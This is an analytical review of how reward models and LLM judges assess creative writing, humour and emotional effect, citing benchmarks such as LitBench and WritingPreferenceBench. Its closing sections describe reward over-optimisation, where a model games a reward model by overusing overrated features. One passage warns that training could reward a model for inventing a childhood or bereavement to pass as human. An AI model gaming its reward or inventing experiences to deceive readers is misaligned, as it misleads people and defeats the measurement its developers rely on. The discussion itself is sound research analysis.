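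Lambert sees no market incentive to build a model that writes beautifully, and he doubts that any developer would give up ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. His example is GPT-4.5, which wrote somewhat better than its contemporaries but was slow and uneconomic, so OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch. This is weak evidence about the demand for good writing, because a model so expensive to run might have failed however well it wrote.

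Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers in January 2026 that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Altman defended that decision but said he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

These incentives explain why developers have spent little on measuring literary quality, but they don't imply that a serious attempt would fail. Lambert doesn't think the problem is fundamental. He thinks Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 earned praise for its fiction because of careful work on its data or training, and that a company could improve a model's writing much more by redesigning post-training around it. He expects someone to pay for this eventually, but doesn't expect the resulting model to come close to the best human writers within a few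 years.

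## How well do reward models pick the better piece of writing?

Reward models trained on one online community's votes predict its other votes about 78% of the time. General-purpose reward models and LLM judges do worse, usually agreeing with people on 50 to 70% of pairs of creative texts, where chance is 50%. Most of these figures come from two benchmarks, LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench, whose published conclusions conflict. On LitBench, Fein and colleagues found that ordinary scoring models did as well as any other kind, and that writing out reasons before the verdict made a trained judge worse. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced WritingPreferenceBench, concluded that scoring models barely beat chance and that a good judge probably needs to reason first.

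### Votes and annotators

LitBench consists of pairs of stories that people wrote for the same prompt on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. In each pair, the one with more upvotes is labelled the better story. Because votes depend on more than the writing, Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later than the loser. They also required at least 10 votes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between their vote counts. Longer stories still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The training pairs date from before 2023 and the test pairs from after 2 January 2023.

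Filtering the data mattered more than the amount of it. Fein and colleagues also trained small scoring models on less filtered data and tested them on the filtered pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without the length filter, even though both training sets were at least roughly nine times as large as the filtered one. The model trained without the length filter strongly preferred the longer story.

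Some labels still reflect chance. The filters allow a gap as small as 14 votes to 10, and 24 readers choosing between two stories by coin toss would split at least that unevenly 54% of the time. A voter may also have read only one of the two stories. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social motives affect voting and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow.

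For WritingPreferenceBench, two creative writing instructors outlined the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and 20 language models each wrote five answers to every prompt. Eleven annotators from a professional service, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored answers from 0 to 3. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

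| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Reddit users | 20 language models |
| Labels | Upvotes | Scores from trained annotators |
| Test pairs | 2,480 English | 1,200 English, 600 Chinese |
| Training pairs | 43,827 | None |
| Best scoring model | 78% | 62.6% (English) |
| Best LLM judge | 73% | 68.7% (English) |

The preferred texts in Ying and colleagues' pairs are longer on average than the rejected ones, which contradicts their description of the pairs as matched for correctness and length. The matching was meant to leave only creativity, style and emotional effect to separate the two texts. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long answers account for much of the gap. In Chinese, the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. Ying and colleagues don't report how often the longer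 text in a pair won, so we can't tell how well a judge would do by length alone.

The pairs don't test taste alone, either. Preferred English texts scored 2.9 on average and rejected ones 1.6, while rejected Chinese texts averaged only 1.1. The scoring guide describes a text that scores 1 as formulaic or flawed, comparable to a middle-school essay, and possibly in the wrong language. Many of these pairs therefore differ clearly in quality, which makes it more surprising that so many models got them wrong.

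Much of the benchmark isn't literary. The percentages in Ying and colleagues' results imply that about 470 of the 1,200 English pairs are functional or promotional documents, such as résumés, product manuals and advertisements. About 320 are fiction and 25 are poems.

### From human stories to machine stories

On LitBench, the best scoring model, built on Llama 8B, matched the forum's votes in 78% of pairs. A generative reward model trained to output only the letter of the better story did almost equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best LLM judge at 73%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and GPT-4.1 at 70%. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 58% without special training, so training on the votes raised agreement by about 20 percentage points for a model of that size.

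Larger models have been little more accurate. Fein and colleagues found no significant gain from size among generative models trained to give only a letter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 of the same training pairs and reached 79% accuracy on another 1,000. Accuracy may be levelling off just below 80% because the remaining votes are close to random or depend on things outside the text.

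The 78% figure also depends on training and testing on data from the same forum. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, ran six publicly available reward models on LitBench and found accuracies from 57% to 70%. The most accurate was UltraRM-13B, a scoring model, while RM-R1-14B, which reasons before giving a verdict, reached 65%. Ying and colleagues tested no reward models trained on their own annotators' scores, so the 57 to 70% range is a fairer comparison with WritingPreferenceBench than 78%.

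Reward models are usually used to rank stories written by a language model, but LitBench's test pairs contain only stories by people. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their best reward model to pick out the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers compared each pair. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41% of the time.

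This test should have been easy, because each pair matched a story from the top of the reward model's ranking with one from the bottom. But stories by one language model differ less than stories by different people, and general readers may disagree too much for any judge to exceed about 65% agreement with them. The result supports Fein and colleagues' claim that what the model learned from Reddit carries over to machine-written fiction, but it doesn't support their description of the agreement as consistent. They also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test. If Claude judged the same pairs, the test favoured the reward model, because the pairs were chosen using that model's highest and lowest scores.

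### Checking the 81.8% figure

Ying and colleagues report average accuracies of 52.7% for scoring models, 53.9% for LLM judges and 81.8% for generative reward models. The first two figures are averages over several models in English and Chinese, but the third is the English result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two generative models, also from the RM-R1 family, scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. All three average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. One scoring model, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6% in English, about the same as the second-best generative model.

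The 81.8% is doubtful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs. Sampling error can't explain a gap of 22 points on 1,200 pairs. The two papers nearly agree on another model in the family, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, at 57.4% and 56.8%. The row with the 81.8% also contains a score that seems impossible. The model's 85.9% on English scripts doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 23, though every other reward model's score does. A typing error or an average over repeated runs could produce such a number.

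The order of the two texts could also have inflated the result. Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order changed this model's accuracy by 12 points on a test of instruction-following. Ying and colleagues don't describe how they ordered the texts for generative reward models. If the preferred text appeared in one position more often, a model that tended to pick that position would have scored higher.

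The results for scoring models also have problems. One of the four, NVIDIA's AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, so its 46.8% in English is weak evidence about reward models for writing. Its English row is also almost identical to Skywork-Gemma-2-27B's, with the same average, the same standard deviation and the same scores in seven of the eight genres. The rows differ only on functional documents (48.0% against 49.0%). Two unrelated models would almost never match so closely, so one row is probably a copying error. If the Skywork row is the wrong one, Ying and colleagues have no English evidence for their claim that a scoring model with 27 billion parameters does no better than smaller ones.

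Ying and colleagues also call the scoring models' average statistically indistinguishable from chance. That may be true of the average, but individual models differ widely. On 1,200 pairs, guessing would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so RM-Mistral's 62.6% is far above chance. Some LLM judges score well below chance. OpenAI's o3 matched the annotators on only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which guessing would almost never produce. It must have tended to pick the texts that annotators rejected, or to pick the position where those texts appeared more often.

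A rough correction removes most of the gap between generative and scoring reward models. Using Xu and colleagues' 59.8% instead of 81.8%, the three generative models average 60% in English. If the duplicated row is counted only once, the scoring models average 54%. A six-point gap between two groups of three models, trained on different data, is weak evidence that either design is better.

### Swings between genres

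Ying and colleagues consider the models' instability across genres their most worrying result. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, which is consistent with 2 correct answers out of 11 and 8 out of 13. The other scoring models' Chinese poetry scores (54.5%, 63.6% and 81.8%) also fit a total of 11 pairs. Ying and colleagues state that each of the 51 categories has at least 20 pairs in each language, but that would require at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and there are only 600.

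The samples are so small that random guessing would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points across the eight Chinese genres. The four scoring models' reported standard deviations range from 8.2 to 11.3, so their Chinese results are not good evidence that they judge some genres better than others.

The English samples are larger, and random guessing would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. Several models are well above that, as high as 15.4, so some of the variation is probably real. The duplicated row's score on English fiction, 33.9% on roughly 300 pairs, is much too far below 50% to be chance, although it isn't clear which model it belongs to. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges also scored below 50% on English scripts, but they all judged the same 23 pairs, so a few unusual scripts could have lowered all their scores.

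### Newer judges

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested more recent models on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, in English and Chinese. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times.

A contradictory judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair. If f is the share of such pairs and a is the judge's accuracy on the rest, then

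overall accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f) · a

The last column of the table solves this for a, assuming that every answer was a valid choice.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Contradicted itself | Accuracy when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
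| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs when the order was swapped, but it agreed with the annotators on 72% of the roughly 100 pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Those pairs were probably the easier ones. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge, but it agreed with the annotators on only 57% of the pairs where it was consistent. A developer can discard many unreliable verdicts by testing both orders, but can't assume that the remaining ones match human taste. With only 263 pairs, differences of three or four points between judges could be due to chance.

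These newer judges don't improve on the best older ones. In Ying and colleagues' study, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 67% and 65% of pairs across both languages. Both models also wrote some of the texts they judged, which may have affected their scores. Chen and colleagues didn't test a Claude or Gemini model, and the judges they used are no longer the strongest available.

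Giving the judges written criteria barely changed their accuracy on creative writing. The eight judges that Chen and colleagues tested, including an older GPT-4o-mini, averaged 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. On a set of research reports, a rubric raised the average from 55% to 71%. A different use of rubrics looks slightly more promising. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model to write criteria for each prompt and another to apply them. Together the two models reached 63.2% on the English pairs, although neither had trained on this kind of writing comparison. That is about the same as RM-Mistral, which gives only a score.

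### Reasoning before the verdict

On LitBench, generative reward models that answered with only a letter reached 78% accuracy, and those that reasoned first reached 72%. Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. But they trained the reasoning models to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, which matched the votes only 70% of the time, less often than a model trained directly on votes. The reasoning models ended up close to GPT-4.1's accuracy. Imitation also trains a model to reproduce every word of the reasons, although only the final letter affects accuracy.

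Training models to imitate people's critiques doesn't reliably help either. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two models on critiques that people had written of chatbot answers, and accuracy on LitBench fell from 62.8% to 60.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 67.0% to 63.8% for Gemma 3 12B. The critiques covered general requests, so critiques of fiction might have worked better.

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than imitation did when Raychev and colleagues tested both on stories from LitBench. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasons and is rewarded when its verdict matches the human preference label. A 4-billion-parameter model matched the labels 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% with reinforcement learning. At all five sizes tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, models that reasoned first were more accurate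 than models that gave only a verdict.

The smaller model's 83.2% isn't comparable with Fein and colleagues' 78%, because it measures agreement with labels from Raychev and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge, which matches Reddit votes 79% of the time. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the smaller one would match the votes about 69% of the time. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models that reasoned were trained with reinforcement learning, while those that gave only a letter were trained to imitate the correct letter. They also found that the more accurate judge was often worse for training a writer.

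WritingPreferenceBench gives little evidence that reasoning helps models judge writing. All three of its generative reward models reason before judging, so reasoning can't explain why one scored 57% and another 82%. Among the LLM judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, was the most accurate judge of English writing at 68.7%, while o3 scored 48.1% with its reasoning effort set to high. However, these models also differ in their training. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

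The evidence fits a narrower conclusion than either benchmark's. Teaching a judge to imitate someone else's reasons tends to help little or do harm, but a judge that reasons before deciding can become much more accurate when it is rewarded for correct verdicts. Its stated reasons may still be poor, because with only two possible verdicts, a judge that reasons badly picks the right one about half the time and then gets the same reward as one that reasons well. On general chat requests, Li, Wang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the correct verdicts from one such judge came with reasons that largely missed a human critic's main argument. Adding a reward for covering the points a human critic would raise cut that share to 17%.

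## Can a reward model learn what is funny or moving?

A reward model can learn which jokes a particular crowd will vote for, and after a few thousand examples it can predict those votes about as well as professional humorists do. Whether it can also train a better joke writer is much less certain. A reward model can also learn what emotions readers usually report after reading a text, but their response depends partly on who they believe wrote it, which isn't in the text.

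### What a joke needs

Each week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. One caption for a cartoon that combined golf with a UFO was "Ok, just figured out why those foursomes in front of us disappeared." To get the joke, a reader must know that golfers play in groups of four and often wait for the group ahead. The reader must also connect the delay with the aliens immediately at the end of the sentence, and not before.

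A fixed score for the caption ignores whether the reader knows golf and whether they have already read the joke and so lost the surprise. People who read many lighthouse stories lose interest gradually, but a joke can lose most of its effect after one hearing. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which 90% of the 1,008 jokes ChatGPT produced repeated the same 25 templates. A rater seeing one of those jokes for the first time could reasonably have given it a high mark.

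Ajayi and Mitra also argue that next-token prediction itself works against comedy because it favours the continuation a reader expects. This overstates the problem, since a model trained on enough jokes can learn that an ending that would be improbable in a news report may be quite probable after the set-up of a joke. Preference training is a more plausible cause, because raters tend to like familiar text and surprise disappeared from Olmo's fiction mainly during DPO.

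### Predicting the caption crowd

Readers send in more than 6,000 captions for each cartoon, and other readers rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. According to *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026), researchers led by Jifan Zhang had assembled 250 million of these ratings by 2024 and found that language models ranked the captions differently from people. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that each caption has between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings. The ranking therefore depends much less on chance than a label from one rater does.

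*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest into a test in which models had to match captions to cartoons, pick the winning captions and explain why they were funny. Versions of GPT-4 later identified the more popular of two captions only 67 to 70% of the time.

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised that figure to 82.4%. Each pair combined a caption from the crowd's top ten with one ranked around 1,000th. The model read a description of each cartoon instead of seeing it, so they first corrected mistakes in 89 of the 379 machine-written descriptions. They then had OpenAI's o1-preview explain each caption, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to name the funnier one. They trained the model on only 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on the other 100. They also tested it on harder pairs, in which one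 caption had ranked in the thirties and the other just below 300th.

| Percentage of pairs matching the crowd | Top 10 against 1,000th | 30th against 300th |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Five experts, average | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

The experts were cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts connected to the contest. The best of them was Bob Mankoff, who created the contest and co-wrote the paper. In Zhou and colleagues' own figures, he scored three points higher than their model, although they claim at one point that it outperforms even the best expert. The model's lead over the average expert could be due to chance, because the experts judged only 50 cartoons.

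"Expert-level" is also a narrow claim here, because the model and the experts were both scored on how often they agreed with the crowd. The model was trained to predict the crowd's choice, while the experts chose the caption they found funnier, so an expert who rejected a popular but obvious joke lost a point. The result therefore shows that a model can learn one audience's taste from a modest number of examples, but not that it judges humour as experts do.

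The gain from training may be smaller than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, prompted GPT-4o reaches 76% with the same kind of explanations, so fine-tuning would add only about six points. Describing the audience to the model helped very little. Zhou and colleagues tried nine personas, and the most successful, a female lawyer, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs, a difference that chance could explain. Telling the model to judge as Bob Mankoff did not change its accuracy.

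Explaining why a caption is meant to be funny was also easier than predicting whether people would laugh. A humour expert approved of more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations, but adding them to GPT-4o's prompt raised its prediction accuracy only from 73% to 76%.

### Ten cards and one player

Fettach and colleagues compared newer models' choices with those of individual players instead of a crowd. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with the funniest card available. The researchers took 4,947 rounds from an online version. In each round, a player had chosen one of ten cards, and the researchers gave the same cards to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Guessing would match the player's choice 10% of the time. The models matched it between 13% and 18% of the time, and Claude came closest to the players.

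These low figures don't prove that the models judge humour poorly, because each round records only one person's choice and nobody knows how often a second player would have picked the same card. The best available guide to this comes from two simple predictors that Fettach and colleagues fitted to 84,110 other rounds. One always chose the card that had won most often, regardless of the sentence, and was right 19.1% of the time. The other also took account of the sentence and was right 19.8% of the time.

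A fixed score for each card did better than all five models, even though it did not account for the joke that the card completed. As with the captions and LitBench's Reddit stories, data from the right audience helped more than general ability. But the fixed score still failed to predict four in five choices. Those choices may depend on how the card fits the sentence or on the player's taste, or they may be unpredictable.

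The models agreed with one another in 21 to 45% of rounds, much more often than they agreed with the players. Fettach and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a sense of humour that differs from people's. But some of the gap would appear even without such a difference, because models that always chose the most popular card would agree with each other every time and with the players only 19% of the time.

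The subjects of the chosen cards are better evidence for a shared taste. Cards about politics and society made up 14% of the players' choices but 6 to 8% of the models', and cards about identity made up 10% of the players' choices but 3 to 5% of the models'. Every model except GPT-5.2 chose bodily humour far more often than the players did. Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training steers models away from some kinds of transgressive joke. They tested only finished models, so they can't separate that effect from the effects of pretraining.

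Some of the choices had little to do with humour. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list, and Grok favoured the last. When the researchers shuffled the same ten cards, the models repeated their choice only 50 to 63% of the time.

### From ranking jokes to writing them

Zhou and colleagues propose using their caption judge to help a model write jokes, but they didn't try it. A judge that does well on pairs of captions may still not help a model write good ones. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 captions and one is brilliant. A judge with an 82% chance of preferring the brilliant caption to each of the others will rank about 180 of them above it.

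The harder pairs are closer to what a writer needs. Out of 6,000 submissions, the 30th and the 300th are both in the top 5%, and the fine-tuned model was right on those pairs 63% of the time. It is much better at recognising a weak caption than at choosing between two good ones. Ranking also requires someone else to write the good caption, and in the contest thousands of people submit captions each week.

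Ajayi and Mitra trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write jokes, and compared SFT with preference training. For each of 1,200 prompts, two larger models wrote 24 jokes in the voices of six comic characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B then ranked the jokes. Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned the Qwen model on the ten best jokes for each prompt, then used DPO to train it further on pairs of jokes, one from the top five and one from the bottom five.

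DPO made no measurable difference. On 400 new prompts, the Llama judge rated the SFT version at 1,128 and the DPO version at 1,124, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. At that gap, the SFT version would win 50.6% of matchups between the two. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, rated the DPO version slightly higher, at 1,138 against 1,132.

This isn't strong evidence against preference training for humour, because no person labelled the DPO pairs. The same judge had already selected the SFT examples, so the pairs mostly repeated what the model had already learned. The judge also favoured the small model over Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a margin equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons. That result is hard to interpret because the small model had learned from jokes this judge had selected.

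In a small check against human taste, three people judged 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them. If that figure means all three made the same choice, it is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The LLM judge matched the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight, though Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as well above chance.

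Two of their other experiments show that training can make a model's jokes worse. Versions of the model that learned to plan each joke before telling it usually ranked lower, and Ajayi and Mitra found that they tended to explain the joke. They also fine-tuned the SFT model on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They attribute the drop to the difference between live delivery and written punchlines. Another possible reason is that many of the jokes relied on news that readers no longer had in mind, since they came from a collection titled "Expired comedy (topical humor)".

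### Stories that absorb readers

Surveys of emotional effect often measure absorption, the feeling of being carried into a story. Deena Skolnick Weisberg, a psychologist at Villanova University, and colleagues measured it in *Bot or not*. According to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each participant that either a person or an AI had written the story, and this was sometimes false.

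Participants found the ChatGPT stories more absorbing and rated their quality higher. They also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. Weisberg suggests that the ChatGPT stories were easier to read and take in, and that participants may have preferred human authors because they wanted authenticity.

The number of readers makes the result precise for these six stories, but three stories of each kind can't represent human and machine fiction in general. Absorption is also only part of emotional effect, since a thriller can absorb a reader for an hour without moving them.

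In two further experiments, 905 adults read one story by a human and one by ChatGPT, and guessed who had written them. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Weisberg and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably tell the difference. But if participants had to say which of the two stories was human, 40% is too far below 50% to be chance with several hundred people. Many would have taken the ChatGPT story for the human one, perhaps because they liked it more. Experience with fiction didn't improve their guesses, but familiarity with AI did.

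Chu and Liu (2024) found a similar pattern with GPT-4. Its stories often absorbed readers as much as human-written stories from earlier studies. When a label named an AI as the author, readers felt less absorbed and argued more with what they read.

### Empathy with an invented life

In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024) measured empathy, which is closer to being moved. In June 2023, they asked 985 people to write a story from their own lives and then read two others, one by a person and one by ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. Participants answered seven questions about whether they shared the narrator's feelings, understood the narrator's point of view and identified with the narrator.

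The human story always came from a collection of 1,568 personal stories, from which a program picked one that resembled the participant's own. In half of the experiments, the program picked the ChatGPT story from a similar collection. In the others, ChatGPT read the participant's story and wrote a new one in response. The table shows average empathy on a five-point scale:

| ChatGPT's story | Readers knew the authors | Human story | ChatGPT story |
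|---|---|---|---|
| From a collection | No | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| From a collection | Yes | 4.10 | 3.61 |
| Written for the reader | No | 3.96 | 4.30 |
| Written for the reader | Yes | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Human stories drew more empathy in only two of the four conditions, although Shen and colleagues summarise the results as greater empathy with human stories in almost all conditions. ChatGPT's stories drew more in one of the other two, and the difference in the remaining one could be due to chance. The comparison in the bottom half is also uneven, because only ChatGPT could borrow details from the participant's story.

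That advantage would matter in preference training, where a reward model receives the prompt as well as the answer. If users described their own troubles and rated the stories they got back, a reward model could learn that people respond to stories resembling their own lives. Training would then make a language model more likely to invent matching experiences. One participant noticed the method and complained of "an AI generated response based on keywords from my experience".

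Telling readers that ChatGPT wrote a story lowered their empathy with it by 0.2 to 0.3 points, whether the story came from the collection or responded to the reader. When explaining their ratings, they also mentioned the narrator's emotions less and the story's authenticity about twice as often. One reader could no longer think of the story as genuine but was still happy to become immersed in it as fiction.

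### What a label changes

Other experiments test the effect of the label alone by keeping the words the same. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people, in which readers judged creative writing more harshly when they believed an AI had written it. The paper reports that this bias was very hard to remove.

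The effect depends on the kind of story. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) told some readers that an AI had written a piece of contemporary fiction, and those readers felt less absorbed in it. In a second experiment with 489 people, the AI label again reduced absorption in contemporary fiction, but not in science fiction.

An authorship label can also change how people read a text, before they rate it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reviews an experiment in which people read identical metaphors that they believed came from either a famous poet or a computer program. When they believed the poet had written the metaphors, they understood them faster, found more meaning in them and offered richer interpretations. Readers seem to put more effort into a text, and get more out of it, when they think a person wrote it.

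### Two poems from the same prompt

In *Human versus artificial creativity*, the cognitive scientist and poet Keith Holyoak (2025) describes two poems, one his own and one by GPT-5. Holyoak's house had burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins. Two months after the fire, he heard a dying prince in a television series speak of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. Over the next three and a half months, he wrote an 18-line poem called "The Sifter". Given the prince's words and a request for 18 lines, GPT-5 finished its poem in under half a minute.

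Two expert poets, one a senior poet, editor and critic and the other an award-winning youth laureate, read both poems without knowing which was which. Both preferred Holyoak's and correctly identified the other as GPT-5's. The senior poet called GPT-5's version a closed system of platitudes, and the laureate found it bland and old-fashioned in form. Both noticed that Holyoak's poem varied its stanzas, moving between formal verse and short fragments of memory.

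Holyoak selected two judges to compare one poem by a person with one by GPT-5. Holyoak revised the human poem for months, while GPT-5 wrote its poem in one attempt from a plain request. The judges also had to guess which poem was the machine's, so their guesses and preferences may have influenced each other. The comparison shows what two experts valued in this pair, but little about how often experts would prefer human poems.

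Holyoak also asked GPT-5 to interpret "The Sifter", which had never been online. GPT-5 described the poem as a meditation on ageing and failing memory that ends in renewal, and pointed to the contrast between its two styles. Holyoak found nothing to dispute in the analysis. The more useful finding for reward models is that GPT-5 could explain how the better poem worked, even though it had written platitudes itself.

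Holyoak also argues that some of a poem's value lies outside its words. Anything that protects a foot can be a shoe, but only a foot can make a footprint, and an identical mark made another way is a fake. If art is partly like a footprint, a machine's poem lacks something however good it sounds. Many readers would disagree with this view of art, but the experiments with labels show that many of them respond in line with it.

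### Being moved, seeing the intention and caring who wrote it

A rater who prefers a sad story may have felt sad, or may only have recognised that the story was meant to be sad. The rater may also have valued it as a real person's experience. An ordinary preference label records all of these as the same choice.

The intended effect is the easiest to learn from text. A deathbed, an unsent letter and a newborn's gaze are all described in the text, and readers will mostly agree about what they are meant to make them feel. Language models can already explain such effects, as GPT-5 did with Holyoak's poem and o1-preview did with the captions. But a correct explanation of a joke is little evidence that anyone laughed, and a reward model that learned only to recognize intended effects would give high scores to any story with a deathbed in it, even if the story moved no one.

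Learning whether readers were moved is harder but possible. If most people in an audience report being moved by one story and not by another, a reward model can learn to predict those reports, as Zhou's model learned to predict votes. It would be learning that audience's average response on a first reading.

Raters' working conditions make it harder for a reward model to learn what is moving. Someone who compares dozens of sad stories in a day will probably stop feeling much and start choosing the story that seems sadder rather than the one that moved them more. The data would not show this change. A developer could ask raters separately whether a story moved them and whether it was meant to, and could limit how many stories each person reads.

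The value of human authorship can't be learned from text alone, because the same words receive different ratings under different labels. Adding the label to the reward model's input would let it predict those ratings, but would not help it train a writer. In the simplest case, a text's score is the sum of two parts:

r(text, author) = s(text) + h(author)

The language model writes all the drafts that training compares, so h, the bonus for being human, is the same for each draft and cancels out. The model can't get this bonus by writing better.

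If raters don't know who wrote a story, they may guess, and then favour whatever looks human to them. A reward model can learn the signs they rely on because those signs are in the text. Training a language model against it would reward passing as a person, for example by inventing a childhood or a bereavement. If raters know that an AI wrote every story, the effect of the label may still vary by genre. Messingschlager and Appel's readers minded an AI author in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction, so training on labelled stories could push a model towards science fiction even if it wrote both equally well.

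## What happens when a model is trained hard against a writing reward?

A language model is over-optimised when its score under a reward model keeps rising while its writing gets worse. Early gains may come from real improvements, such as following the prompt and finishing the plot. Once those run out, the model can often raise its score most easily by writing more of whatever the reward model overrates.

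Suppose that, in the pairs a reward model learned from, the better story usually contained one or two striking metaphors. Scoring metaphors highly would help it predict readers' choices. A language model trained against it would learn to use three metaphors in a paragraph, and later ten. No story in the original pairs had ten in a paragraph, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn that readers would give up long before the end.

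### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this failure develops. Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained a language model against the smaller models.

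The small models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two formulas:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the language model and its starting point. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and are unrelated to the penalty weight β. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers with its parameters fixed, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

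If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, reinforcement learning produces a gain of 1 at a distance of 1. The gain peaks at 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, then falls to zero at a distance of 12.2, where the answers are no better than before training.

Random errors alone can't produce this fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and the two vary equally, then a story that scores four points above average is typically two points better than average. The score overstates how good the story is, but higher-scoring stories are still typically better. For quality to fall, some texts must get high scores because of the features that make them bad, like the ten metaphors.

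Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use their curve to work out how many comparisons to buy.

The KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings could change this result.

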